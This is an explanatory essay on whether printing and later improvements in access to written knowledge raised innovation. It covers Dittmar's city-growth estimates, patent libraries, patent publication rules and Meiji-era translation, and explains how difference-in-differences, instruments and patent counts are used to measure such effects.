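# Did printing, the telegraph and the internet measurably raise innovation rates?

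## How economists measure whether a technology raised innovation

Communication technologies make it easier to copy, find or send information. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Britain cut the price of a letter to a penny in 1840, telegraph lines spread from the 1840s, and American businesses took up the internet in the second half of the 1990s. Inventors and scientists work largely by recombining what other people already know, so economists have good reason to expect that each of these changes raised the innovation rate, which is the number of new ideas or inventions that people produce per year, in one place or in the world. It is hard to measure whether they did, and by how much.

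Measuring a technology's effect on innovation is difficult largely because the places that get it first differ from the rest. Printers in the 1480s looked for financial backers and steady demand for books, and larger towns had more of both. According to Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, 30% of the European cities with population records had a press by 1500, but those cities held 58% of the urban population. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2014), in *Information Technology and the Distribution of Inventive Activity*, similarly point out that the skills firms needed for advanced internet use were concentrated in big cities. A simple comparison of places with and without the technology would therefore mix its effect with that of whatever had already made the first group large and inventive.

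Comparing a place's innovation before and after it adopted a technology doesn't isolate the technology's effect, because other things changed at the same time. The century after Gutenberg also brought Atlantic trade and the Reformation, telegraph lines often went up beside new railways, and as the internet spread in the 1990s, firms were moving production abroad and splitting up their supply chains.

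### What to count

For recent centuries, economists usually measure innovation by counting patents. A patent is a government grant that lets an inventor exclude others from using an invention for a set number of years in return for publishing a description of it. In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, Griliches (1998) lists the basic problems with this measure: inventors cannot patent everything, they choose not to patent much of what they could, and the patents they do take out vary enormously in value.

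In *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, a review of the research, Clancy is fairly sure that inventors patent less than half of what they invent. Manufacturers report patenting about half of their new products and a third of their new processes. Researchers who start from lists of inventions entered for prizes generally find matching patents for only 10–30% of them. Many patents also protect little of value. Owners of American patents from 1994 let 20% of them lapse after four years, and almost 60% before the full term, rather than pay the renewal fees.

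The errors in patent counts aren't random, so a bigger sample doesn't remove them. Among American firms with more than $1 billion in annual sales, 69% rate patents as somewhat or very important, against 24% of firms with sales below $10 million. Patent offices also grant applications at different rates. Griliches reports that into the 1970s the French office granted over 90% and the German office about 35%. A raw comparison of two cities or countries is therefore a poor measure of innovation, and careful studies compare each place with its own earlier patenting. Forman and colleagues acknowledge that this still assumes the habit of patenting did not change along with the technology. That assumption could easily be wrong. Cheap post makes it easier to apply to a distant patent office, so the count would rise with no extra inventing.

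Citation weighting partly accounts for differences in patents' value by giving a patent more weight the more often later patents cite it. In one large sample of patents held by listed American firms, the average patent had slightly more than 10 citations, 16% had none, and the top 5% had more than 38. Citations correlate with other signs of value, such as a firm's stock price, but they are still a rough guide. A notorious patent on a method of swinging on a swing has 22 citations, which Clancy suspects are mostly protests or jokes. Communication technologies add a problem of their own, because if they make older patents easier to find, inventors may cite more of them without having learned more from them.

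For science, the equivalent measures are papers and citations. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, treat a researcher's yearly publication count as a noisy measure of true productivity, since a year with no papers may reflect only chance in publishing. Counting papers per person adds another distortion. If two scientists who used to write one paper each now write two together, each one's count doubles but the total stays the same.

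None of this is available for the fifteenth century. Dittmar uses city growth instead, because no one has city-level income figures for the period and the wage series cover only 20 cities, eight of them as far back as the early 1400s. The historians whose data Dittmar uses identified 2,204 European cities that reached 5,000 inhabitants at some time between 1000 and 1800, but only 202 of them have a population figure for every century from 1300 to 1800. The argument for using population is that more people died in towns than were born there, so a town grew only if migrants came, and migrants came for wages and opportunity. City growth is still a distant proxy for innovation, because a port can grow through trade without any new inventions, and the migrants it gains are lost to other places.

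Economists usually measure innovation across a whole economy by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If output grows by 3% in a year and the combined inputs by 2%, total factor productivity grows by about 1%. This measure includes the effects of useful ideas that nobody patented, but a new idea affects it only once firms use it. It also reflects anything else that changes output without changing inputs, such as machines standing idle in a slump.

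The two kinds of measure can diverge widely. In Clancy's chart for the United States, productivity growth drops sharply in the 1970s while patent applications hold steady. Both rise from 1980 to 2000, after which productivity growth falls to new lows as applications reach new highs. Jacob Schmookler, the economist who first compared the two in the early 1950s, found little correlation and, as Griliches recounts, eventually concluded that patents measure inventive effort more than its results. Series that weight patents by their estimated value follow productivity more closely. Even so, two studies of the same technology can both be right when one finds more patents and the other finds no extra productivity.

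### Comparing places

Economists most often use difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in places that got the technology and subtracts the change in places that had not yet got it. Suppose a connected town goes from 40 patents a year to 60 while an unconnected one goes from 80 to 90. The estimated effect is (60 − 40) − (90 − 80) = 10 patents a year. The second town's longstanding lead does not affect the estimate, because the method compares only changes.

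The method requires "parallel trends", meaning that without the technology, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets this out formally, along with the condition that nobody reacts before the technology arrives. The estimate depends on whether researchers assume equal changes in number or in percentage. If the two towns would have grown by the same percentage instead of the same number, the first would have reached 45 without the technology, and the gain is 15, not 10. Researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years. This is worth doing, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often have too little statistical power to detect a real divergence, so passing one is only weak evidence that the assumption holds.

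Technologies reach different places at different dates, which has raised some concern about older studies. The standard regression partly compares newly connected towns with towns that were connected earlier. If the early towns' gains are still building, the regression subtracts them and can give a negative estimate even when every town has gained. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 regressions from 116 economics papers with newer methods that avoid the problem. The sign flipped in 12.0–14.9% of comparisons, but much of that was noise, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 0.7–2.4%. So use of the older method alone is not much of a reason to discard a study. Hull's exercise does not address failures of parallel trends, which seem the bigger worry for technologies that went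 to towns already growing.

An instrumental variable addresses that worry because it affects who adopts the technology but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Ackermans (2023), in *Reflections on the 2021 Nobel Memorial Prize*, describes a clean example, the Vietnam-era draft lottery. Men received numbers according to their birth dates, and the army drafted only those below a cut-off, so a difference in later earnings between men with low and high numbers should come from military service and not from the kind of man who enlists. Angrist and Krueger (2001), in *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification*, explain that the method uses only the part of the variation in who gets treated that is unrelated to factors the researcher has left out.

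Dittmar uses distance from Mainz as an instrument for printing. The technique spread outwards with the people who knew it, so nearer towns were more likely to get a press early. If, to use invented numbers, 50% of near towns and 30% of far towns got a press, and the near towns grew by 6 percentage points more, the estimated effect of a press is 6 ÷ (0.50 − 0.30) = 30 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the whole growth difference comes from presses, which no test can prove. Dittmar can only check this indirectly, by testing whether distance from Mainz was already correlated with growth between 1400 and 1500, when no city had had a press for long, and by replacing Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg. The estimate also applies mainly to towns whose adoption depended on distance, so it will exceed the average effect if those towns had the most to gain.

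Poisson regression lets economists estimate percentage effects when some counts are zero. They usually estimate these effects by taking logarithms, but many towns have no patents in a given year, and zero has no logarithm. A common workaround is to add one to every count. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) reports that 48% of the surveyed articles that had this problem added a constant, while 35% used Poisson regression or the closely related negative binomial. Chen and Roth prove that results from adding one depend on the unit of measurement. If a town goes from no patents to one a year, the effect is log(1 + 1) − log(1 + 0) = 0.69. Counting the same patents by the decade, from none to ten, gives log(11) = 2.40.

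Poisson regression models effects as multiples of the average count, so it can handle counts of zero. A coefficient b means a proportional change of exp(b) − 1. A coefficient of 0.7 therefore means roughly a doubling (exp(0.7) − 1 = 1.01), not 0.7 extra patents or a 70% increase. This is the change in the average count, not the average of the towns' percentage changes. If one town goes from 100 patents to 110 and nine others go from one to two, the average count rises by 17%, even though nine of the ten towns doubled.

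### Two towns

The methods described so far assume that a technology doesn't affect the places that lack it. Suppose two towns each have 100 patents a year, one of them gets a telegraph line, and both would have stayed at 100 without it.

Suppose the patent counts go from 100 in each town to 110 in the connected town and 90 in the other. The comparison shows a gain of 20, but the national total is still 200. Ten patents' worth of inventing has moved between the towns, perhaps because the inventors moved, and the comparison counts it twice, as a gain in one town and a loss in the other. Now suppose the counts instead rise to 130 and 120. The comparison shows a gain of 10, but the true gain is 50. The unconnected town has learned from its neighbour, and the comparison subtracts its 20 extra patents as if they would have happened anyway.

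Local studies can therefore overstate or understate the overall effect, and the estimate alone does not show which. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows algebraically that the error from spillovers can be positive, negative or zero. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) proposes correcting for this by comparing both groups with places too far away for the effect to reach. In the example, comparison with a remote third town that stayed at 100 would distinguish the two cases, giving effects of +10 and −10 in the first and +30 and +20 in the second.

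This works if spillovers fade with distance. That is plausible for a new public library, since people will travel only so far to borrow a book. It is much less plausible for the telegraph or the internet, which are meant to make distance matter less. Also, once a network covers the country, there is no remote town left to use for comparison.

### What travels, and whether it lasts

Which of the two cases is closer to the truth probably depends on the kind of knowledge involved. Codified knowledge can be written down and sent, while tacit knowledge is learned by working alongside others. The early printing trade depended on both. Casting durable type took a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept as a trade secret. The first known published account of the process appeared in 1540, in Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia*. Until then, the technique spread through people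 who had learned it in person. Dittmar notes that most of the printers who carried it across Europe had been apprentices of Gutenberg and his partners, or had learned from former apprentices.

Some of that knowledge was simply secret, and a recipe becomes codified once somebody writes it out. Skill in inking and presswork couldn't be taught by letter. If inventing depends on tacit knowledge, people have to move to get it, so the result should be closer to 110 and 90. If codified knowledge is enough, a neighbour can learn it second hand, so the result should be closer to 130 and 120.

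A rise in patents also doesn't show how long the gain will last. A level effect raises the stock of knowledge once, while a growth effect permanently raises the rate at which the stock grows. Growth in knowledge is research effort multiplied by research productivity, so a growth effect needs a lasting rise in that product. A stock of 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches 269 after fifty years. A one-time 10% addition to the stock would bring it to 296, and a permanent rise in growth to 3% would bring it to 438. But if the one-time 10% arrives gradually over the first ten years, growth in that decade also runs at about 3% a year, and researchers who look only at those ten years cannot tell the two effects apart.

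## Printing and the growth of European cities and knowledge

Before Gutenberg, a second copy of a book took almost as much work as the first. Scribes' labour typically made up two-thirds of the cost, and writing faster made the page harder to read. A printer paid much of the cost once, to set the type, and each further copy took little more than paper, ink and some presswork. Scribes also made new mistakes in every copy. Copies from one print run were nearly the same, so scholars in distant cities could check the same table or argue about the same diagram.

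Economists agree that books became much cheaper, but their estimates of the fall differ. Dittmar's 2011 article on printing and cities cites English and Dutch series in which the real price fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Both series are indirect, since one is based on valuations of English estates and the other on the prices of printers' inputs. *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar 2019) instead uses more than 1,600 actual transactions, about half of them from the purchase notes of Hernando Colón, who bought books in 41 cities. It finds that the price of a printed page, measured in days of a labourer's wages, fell by 2.4% a year between 1460 and 1618, or by 1.8% a year after adjusting for changes in format, illustration and subject. The slower rate amounts to a fall of about 94% over the 158 years.

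By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 cities, about one in nine of the European cities in Dittmar's data. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, and insuring and transporting 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days, so printers often reprinted a text from another city instead of shipping copies in. A press could therefore affect its own city in particular, and Dittmar set out to measure that effect.

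### What "60% faster" means

The best-known result from Dittmar's article is that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. But the article contains three main estimates, and they differ a lot.

All three are in log points, the difference between the logarithms of a city's population at two dates. A gap of 0.58 log points means that a city with a press ended up 79% larger than it would have been without one, since exp(0.58) = 1.79. The 60% seems to be a looser statement of this estimate, because Dittmar's summary for the economics site VoxEU reports a 60-point advantage from the Mainz instrument. The average city grew by 0.27 log points over the century, so an extra 0.58 would have roughly tripled its growth rather than raising it by 60%.

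The table applies each estimate to a hypothetical town of 10,000 people that would have grown to 13,000 without a press, which is about average growth for the period. The last column is a rough 95% range, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Method | Cities | Estimate (log points) | Population in 1600 with a press | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with controls | 495 | 0.19 | 15,700 | 14,000–17,700 |
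| Difference-in-differences | 202 | 0.34 | 18,300 | 13,600–24,500 |
| Distance from Mainz as instrument | 410 | 0.58 | 23,200 | 13,200–41,000 |

The controls in the first row include the city's size in 1500, its country, whether it was a capital, port or university town, and how well its region protected property. Spread over the century, the estimates equal 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year.

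Dittmar also checked whether these cities were already growing faster before they had presses. Between 1400 and 1500, which was mostly before presses arrived (in 1476 on average), their advantage was 0.07 log points in the first method and 0.09 in the second. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the standard errors are 0.08 and 0.16, so the data can't rule out an earlier advantage as large as the later one.

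The gain was also concentrated in ports. When Dittmar restricted the difference-in-differences comparison to ports, the advantage was 1.39 log points, a fourfold difference in size. Among cities without ports, it was 0.10 and not statistically significant. Only 16 of the ports had early presses and 29 did not, so much of the main result depends on a few cities. Leaving out the English cities, including London, did not change the results.

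With the first method, cities with presses were ahead by 0.19 log points in 1600, 0.26 in 1700 and 0.30 in 1800. Most of the advantage had appeared by 1600, which looks more like a level effect than a lasting rise in the growth rate.

### Could distance from Mainz matter in other ways?

Printers may have picked towns that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument for early adoption of the press. Doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of getting an early press by about 4 percentage points and its growth over the following century by about 2%. The instrumental estimate of 0.58 is the second effect divided by the first, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. If a third of the effect on growth came through something other than printing, that would account for about 0.19 of the estimate.

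Distance from Mainz could have affected city growth through trade as well as printing, because Mainz lies on the Rhine between the trading cities of the Low Countries and those of northern Italy. Dittmar controls for navigable rivers, ports, latitude and longitude, and the estimate rises to 0.67 when the Italian cities are left out. The most direct check is whether distance from Mainz went with slower growth before presses spread. The result is less reassuring than the article suggests. The coefficient for 1400–1500 is −0.05, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.03 for 1500–1600 on which the whole estimate depends. It is not statistically significant, because its standard error is four times as big, but it isn't distinguishable from −0.03 either. In an earlier version of the article that compared cities within countries, the 1400–1500 coefficient had the opposite sign and was also not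 significant.

Dittmar found no significant effect for any of the cities he tried in place of Mainz, but the estimates are erratic (−14.25 log points for Paris, 1.20 for London), presumably because distance from those cities hardly predicted which places got a press. The test supports the idea that printing spread from Mainz, which historians already accepted. It provides little evidence about whether being near Mainz benefited a city apart from printing.

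Jared Rubin used the same instrument to study the spread of Protestantism. If printing spread Protestantism and Protestantism affected growth, Dittmar's estimate would include that effect, which would still be an effect of printing but not one that came through useful knowledge. Controlling for distance from Wittenberg, Martin Luther's base, left the Mainz coefficients unchanged, and other work found no link between Protestantism and the size of German cities. The estimate near 20% looks much more reliable than the one near 80%.

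### Which books went with growth

If ports gained most, the most likely reason is that presses printed what merchants needed. The first known printed mathematics book, the Treviso Arithmetic of 1478, was for young people who hoped to go into trade. Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. Between 1480 and 1550, printers published hundreds of merchants' manuals, some with tables for calculating interest and tariffs.

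Dittmar (2013) tested this in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* with a different source of variation, the early deaths of people who ran printing firms. The data cover more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities between 1450 and 1600. When a manager died young and a widow or heir took over, the firm's output fell sharply. But new firms then entered, and rivals with similar lists printed more, so the city ended up with more competition and more books. Since early deaths have little to do with a city's economic prospects, the extra printing that followed can help isolate the effect of print on population growth. Plague could bias the estimate because it killed printers and other residents together, though that should make the growth effect look smaller. Access to merchants' manuals was particularly strongly linked to growth, and *New media, competition and growth* (2015), which uses the same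 design, calls the relationship for business education uniquely strong.

Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition* adds religion to the comparison. It links business books to city growth and Protestant books to changes in local institutions. Competition among a city's printers predicted what they printed, and evidence from printers' deaths again confirmed this relationship.

The gains seem to have depended on particular kinds of books, which were a minority. In *Technology of Cultural Transmission I*, Hugh-Jones and Tvede (2022) object that theories of printing treat it as a faster way to send technical knowledge, although a large share of early printed books were religious. By the late 1500s, only about 3% of books were on scientific subjects.

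Manuals could also help a city grow without any new invention, by spreading existing techniques. A merchant in Lisbon, for example, could learn Venetian bookkeeping from a book. Dittmar thinks print probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which moved mainly with skilled workers.

### Science after Gutenberg

Dittmar's preliminary 2019 paper examines science, mainly through about 7,000 salaries on the payrolls of seven Italian universities between 1400 and 1599. The median professor earned about as much as a skilled building worker before printing reached Italy in the late 1460s, and about twice as much by the second quarter of the 1500s. Average pay rose from 2.1 to 3.9 times the skilled wage for professors of scientific subjects, including medicine, and from 1.8 to 2.9 times for other professors. After 1475, science professors' pay rose roughly 28% relative to that of colleagues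 in other subjects, compared with the previous quarter-century. The share of courses on scientific subjects had been falling slightly and then rose.

These records show that universities began to value science more highly, but not that printing was the cause. Nearly every university city had a press early on, so there is no useful comparison group of universities without one, and Dittmar says that distance from Mainz can't help for the same reason. The argument for printing therefore rests on timing. Timing is good evidence against some other explanations, since pay rose before the Reformation began in 1517 and before Europeans reached the Americas. It is weaker evidence against war as an explanation. In the arts faculties, which taught mathematics and astronomy, science pay pulled away from other pay only in the early 1500s, soon after the French invaded Italy, and the economic historian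 Paul David has argued that rulers wanted mathematicians for gunnery and fortification.

Dittmar measures discoveries using two German reference works, Ludwig Darmstaedter's handbook of 1908 and Johann Poggendorff's biographical dictionary of 1863. Darmstaedter lists 1,323 major innovations and discoveries from 1200 to 1650. Their rate was low and flat until about 1450 and then rose steadily, and the number of active scientists in Poggendorff shows the same pattern. After 1450, university cities became 18 percentage points more likely to have an active scientist in any given half-century, and cities with royal courts became 15 points more likely. The average likelihood across all cities and periods was 4%.

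This is the closest thing to a measured innovation rate before and after Gutenberg, but it has a serious flaw because printing preserved records. A discovery from 1380 that survived in two manuscripts was much less likely to appear in a 1908 handbook than one printed in 500 copies in 1560. Dittmar acknowledges this and limits some estimates to cities with presses, but the problem remains because those cities also had no print before the 1450s. Salaries avoid this problem, but they measure demand for scientists rather than innovation.

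### Innovation on the title page

For later centuries, economists can measure new ideas from books. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, uses 285,985 titles printed in England or in English between 1600 and 1800, along with short descriptions of patents. English title pages of the time carried something like an abstract, averaging about 55 words. A language model turns each title into a list of 768 numbers, so that titles with similar meanings have similar numbers. The model was trained mostly on early texts, so it should treat "fire engine" as meaning a steam engine.

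The innovation index then divides a title's average similarity to the 20 closest titles that appeared in its field over the next 20 years by its average similarity to the 20 closest titles from all earlier years. A ratio above one means that the field later came to resemble the title more than it had before. A second index measures how far a title drew on another field by comparing how close it is to that field's recent output with how close earlier titles in its own field were.

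Koschnick uses these to test the economic historian Joel Mokyr's argument that growth took off when theoretical and practical knowledge began to improve each other. Until about 1720, practical books that drew more on theory were less innovative than others in their field and year. Early theory was often wrong. For example, engineers who believed that nature abhors a vacuum expected suction pumps to lift water to any height, but the pumps failed above about ten metres. The relationship turned positive around 1740. By 1760–1779, practical titles that drew twice as much on theory scored 10.6% higher on the innovation index, and theoretical titles that drew twice as much on practice scored 8.3% higher. In that period, none of the 44 other subject classes that Koschnick tried as a source of ideas had as large an effect.

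The index is noisy for any single book. Its correlation with later citations is 0.25 for modern American patents and 0.02 for British patents of 1720–1799, and its correlation with the number of editions a book went through is 0.07. Koschnick stresses that the results are associations. They don't measure how many new ideas Britain produced, and they don't test the effect of printing, which Koschnick treats as a precondition. But England had presses from 1476, so if theory only started to help practice two and a half centuries later, cheap copies can't have been enough by themselves.

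*Human Capital and Industrialization*, a 2015 article by Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer, estimates how many people in each French city followed advanced knowledge. It uses subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work that Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert edited between 1751 and 1772. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once French industry took off, but not before. Literacy was correlated with a city's existing level of development but did not predict its growth. Koschnick likewise finds that fellows of the Royal Society and university-educated authors drew more on other fields. However, subscriptions show where curious and well-off readers lived, and the *Encyclopédie* itself may have done little to make them curious or well-off.

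### Eisenstein and the historians

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the strongest claim for printing in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), where she argued that print made the Scientific Revolution possible by changing how scholars worked. Scholars who had travelled to consult one manuscript at a time could now put several books side by side, notice where they disagreed and combine their contents. Printers' workshops also brought scholars together with craftsmen and merchants, who had had little to do with one another.

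Andreas Vesalius's 1543 anatomy book listed errors in the work of Galen, the ancient authority on medicine. Galileo hurried his telescope discoveries into print in 1610 because he feared someone else would publish first. The historian David Wootton argues that print made authors compete for better instruments and evidence, because they could now publicly claim a discovery.

Historians have objected on several grounds. Anthony Grafton, in a review of the book, compared printing to a prism that bends light, because it redirected movements already under way. Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* that early printed copies were less uniform and less trustworthy than Eisenstein's account requires, and there is plenty of evidence of dishonest practice. In 1496, for example, a witness in Venice complained that rivals stole proof sheets from the pressmen and published their own edition first.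 Toby Huff traces European science to the universities and legal reforms of the 1200s. Steven Shapin opened a book on the subject by writing that "there was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution", questioning whether there was a single event to explain. Paul Dover argues in an interview for the History Unplugged Podcast that cheap paper and a huge increase in handwritten documents would have produced an information revolution even without Gutenberg.

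European science apparently did not grow in the century before printing, so universities alone were probably not sufficient. Eric Chaney's work on surviving manuscripts suggests that scientific output was flat from the mid-1300s to the mid-1400s, and Dittmar finds that university cities had no clear lead in science until after 1450. Italian salaries fit Grafton's prism, since pay was shifting towards teachers of classical languages and rhetoric before printing and towards science afterwards. This evidence is consistent with print mattering because universities and rival courts were already there. DeLong (2026), in *On the Birth of Science as We Know It*, takes this view and counts print networks as one of five forces that reinforced each other. Comparing cities can't separate the effects of five forces that arrived together, so the size of print's share remains a matter of judgment.

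### Why the wider economy shows nothing

Economists have found no effect of printing in economy-wide figures for productivity or income per head, just as they found none for computers until the mid-1990s. Gregory Clark called the effect "unmeasurably small". Mokyr considers the press one of the most important inventions for making knowledge easy to access, but thinks it had little effect on the economy as a whole.

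Their reasoning is partly arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that books made up 0.2% of an economy's output and that the cost of making them fell by two-thirds in fifty years. The saving would be 0.13% of output, or less than 0.003% a year. People bought more books because they were cheaper, but not nearly enough to make printing a large industry.

That calculation leaves out what readers did with the books, and any large effect would have to come from there. Joerg Baten and Jan Luiten van Zanden looked for such an effect by comparing countries, and Dittmar reports that they found a significant association between book production and real wages. However, the wage figures came from a simulation. Rich countries could also afford more books, so higher wages could easily have caused the higher book production.

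Dittmar's city estimates are compatible with the lack of a detectable national effect. The lowest estimate is that printing accounted for 18% of the growth of European cities between 1500 and 1600, making them about 5% larger in 1600 than they would otherwise have been. If one person in ten lived in a city and people produced twice as much there as in the countryside, printing would have raised total output by roughly 0.5% in a hundred years. The highest estimate, 68% of city growth, gives about 2%. No surviving record of the sixteenth-century economy is precise enough to detect either increase. Both figures also assume that cities with presses did not draw their new residents from cities without them. Dittmar offers some evidence for this assumption, but if it is wrong, the increase in total output would be smaller.

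Income per head is also a poor measure of printing's effects in this period, because when a pre-industrial economy became more productive, its population tended to grow until the gain per person had largely gone. War also destroyed some of the gains. Presses helped spread the Reformation, and the religious conflicts that followed included the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), when the output of German presses fell by about 80%. In Germany and the Netherlands, cities with early presses had grown less by 1800 than cities without them.

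## Access to written technical knowledge: libraries, patent collections and manuals

A printing press brought a city printers, booksellers and trade as well as books, so studies of printing can't separate the effect of reading from everything else. Several later episodes allow a better test, because in each, some inventors or scientists gained or lost access to written knowledge while similar ones did not.

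### A patent collection within driving distance

An American patent must describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, but before the internet, patents were hard to get. The Patent Office in Washington kept the full collection and the tools for searching it, and by 1975 only 20 "patent depository libraries" elsewhere offered the same. Inventors who lived far from these collections had to travel, pay a patent agent or rely on the brief abstracts in the office's weekly gazette. Between 1975 and 1997 the office added libraries until every state had at least one. To qualify, an existing library set aside space for twenty years of patents and trained staff to help people search them.

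Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, used this expansion to measure how access to patents affects innovation. Patent protection was the same nationwide, so a new library changed only how easily people nearby could read patents. They counted patents by inventors within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries, from five years before each library opened to five years after, and compared them with patents around 267 federal depository libraries in the same states. Federal depository libraries, which hold laws and other government documents for the public, are a natural control group because 83% of the new patent libraries were also federal depository libraries.

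After a patent library opened, local inventors took out an estimated 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 residents than they otherwise would have, an increase of 18%. The estimates in an earlier version, which Furman and colleagues summarised in 2018, were 2.5 patents and 17%. Estimates using other control groups range from 8% to 20%. The main estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% range from barely above zero to about 35%.

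The 2018 summary describes the effect as insignificant beyond 15 miles, about as far as the typical user travelled. The published estimate for places 15 to 50 miles away is a 12% rise, which is not statistically significant but isn't clearly different from 18% either. Between 50 and 100 miles the estimate is −7%, also insignificant, so the gain probably faded over roughly a commuting distance. A similar pattern appears in the 1700s. Britain began to require written descriptions of patented inventions in 1734, and *Government Transparency and Innovation* (Trlifaj, 2025) cites research by Cox in which patenting then rose only in London, where officials stored the descriptions.

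The main worry about the American comparison is that libraries applied for the designation themselves, so a librarian in a booming region might have applied just as patenting was about to take off. But patenting in the two groups followed similar paths in the five years before the openings. The order of the openings also looks haphazard, with Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, getting patent libraries before San Francisco. Some librarians told Furman and colleagues that one attraction was the annual training trip to Washington. The strictest check, which compares each region only with regions whose own patent libraries had not yet opened, still finds a 13% rise in patenting.

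If inventors had moved towards the libraries, patenting should have fallen around the nearest control libraries, but the 3% drop there was statistically indistinguishable from no change. A new university, by contrast, raised local patenting by 45%, mainly because the population became denser, according to research by Andrews that Furman and colleagues cite.

It also seems unlikely that the libraries just made filing easier, because inventors could already mail an application from anywhere and the rules barred library staff from helping to draft one. The libraries were also cheap. In a 1991–92 survey, the average library spent about $57,000 a year on its patent service, including salaries. The average region had about 725,000 residents, so an extra 3.2 patents per 100,000 residents would be about 23 patents a year, at a cost of roughly $2,500 each.

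### Reading or meeting other readers?

Between 1883 and 1919 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 American public libraries. The best-known library study, *‘Novel’ Ideas* (Berkes and Nencka, 2019), compared towns that built one with towns that received preliminary approval but then turned the money down. Patenting followed the same trend in both groups before construction, then rose in the library towns relative to the others. A later version, *Knowledge Access*, put the gain at 7–11% over the following 20 years. The result is harder to interpret because libraries are also places where people meet, and inventors may gain more from the company than from the books.

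Towns that turned down a free building may have had poorer or less ambitious councils, and the matching trends reduce that concern without removing it. The study lists conversation between patrons, alongside access to scientific knowledge, as a possible mechanism. *Public Libraries*, a summary by the library advocacy group EveryLibrary, reports that patenting also rose among women, immigrants and people of colour. Cheap access may well have mattered most to people with few other ways into technical circles, but classes and contact with other patrons could have helped them as much as books did.

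Furman and colleagues could directly test whether patent libraries worked by introducing inventors to one another. If so, new teams should have gained far more than inventors who had patented before, but new teams' patents rose by 25% and those of repeat inventors and existing teams by 22%. The library buildings had also been open to the public for years, so inventors could already meet there, and only the patent collection was new.

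The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 provides a test of access to technical knowledge that does not involve a library. The Patent Office had kept applications secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. It began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and slow the flow of new inventions.

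*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compares 316,563 American patent applications with "twin" applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. The European office had published applications at 18 months since it opened in 1977, so citations to the twins show how often later inventors would have cited each invention if the United States had not adopted the same rule. After it did, citations to the American patents rose by 14.7% over ten years. They also arrived sooner, though that is partly automatic, since nobody can cite an application that is still secret.

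This result is odd because anyone could already read the same inventions in European documents. Explaining it requires assuming that American inventors mostly didn't look there. There is some support for this, since the effect is larger when measured with Japanese twins, which fewer Americans could read. The data also don't show the harm the Nobel laureates feared. Firms whose applications became public about 16 months sooner increased their research spending by 4%, and American patenting as a whole rose by about 6%, though the second figure is only suggestive.

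### Who could use the text

Patent libraries mostly helped people who already knew how to invent. Patents by lone inventors with an earlier patent rose by 17%. For lone inventors with no earlier patent, the estimated rise was 7%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. There is therefore little sign that the libraries turned members of the public into inventors. Companies that had only recently started patenting gained somewhat more in percentage terms than older companies, so the benefit wasn't confined to established firms.

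The gain was also concentrated in chemistry. In a survey by Harhoff that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours in chemistry and 3 hours in electrical engineering. A chemical patent shows a trained reader exactly which molecule the inventor made, but lawyers can write a circuit patent that reveals much less.

Cheaper science books seem to have helped mathematics more than chemistry, the opposite of the pattern for patent libraries. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser studied a wartime programme that made foreign science books cheaper in the United States. According to a Cato Institute brief on their work, a given price cut led to an 88% larger increase in citations in mathematics than in chemistry. Mathematicians needed little beyond pen and paper to use what they read, while chemists needed a laboratory. The two results are consistent if the chemists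 near patent libraries already had laboratories, and most of the extra patents there did belong to firms.

Readers also need to know the language. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, Japan's new government set out to translate Western technical writing on a huge scale. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2024) found that only countries and colonies with technical texts in their own language shifted their comparative advantage (the set of goods a country is relatively good at producing) towards industries that could use the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. In an earlier version of the paper, Juhász and colleagues found that productivity in those industries in Japan pulled ahead only once the country had as much codified technical knowledge as Germany had in 1870. Japan went from exporting raw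 products to specialising in manufactures in under fifteen years, according to *Not Lost In Translation* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the study.

Comparing industries within Japan controls for reforms that helped every industry equally, such as a more stable government, but not for other help that went to the same industries as the books. Foreign engineers and imported machines would presumably have gone to textiles and steel rather than fishing, at about the same time. The study is also about catching up, since Japanese factories were adopting techniques that British or German ones already used. That can greatly raise a country's productivity without producing any ideas new to the world.

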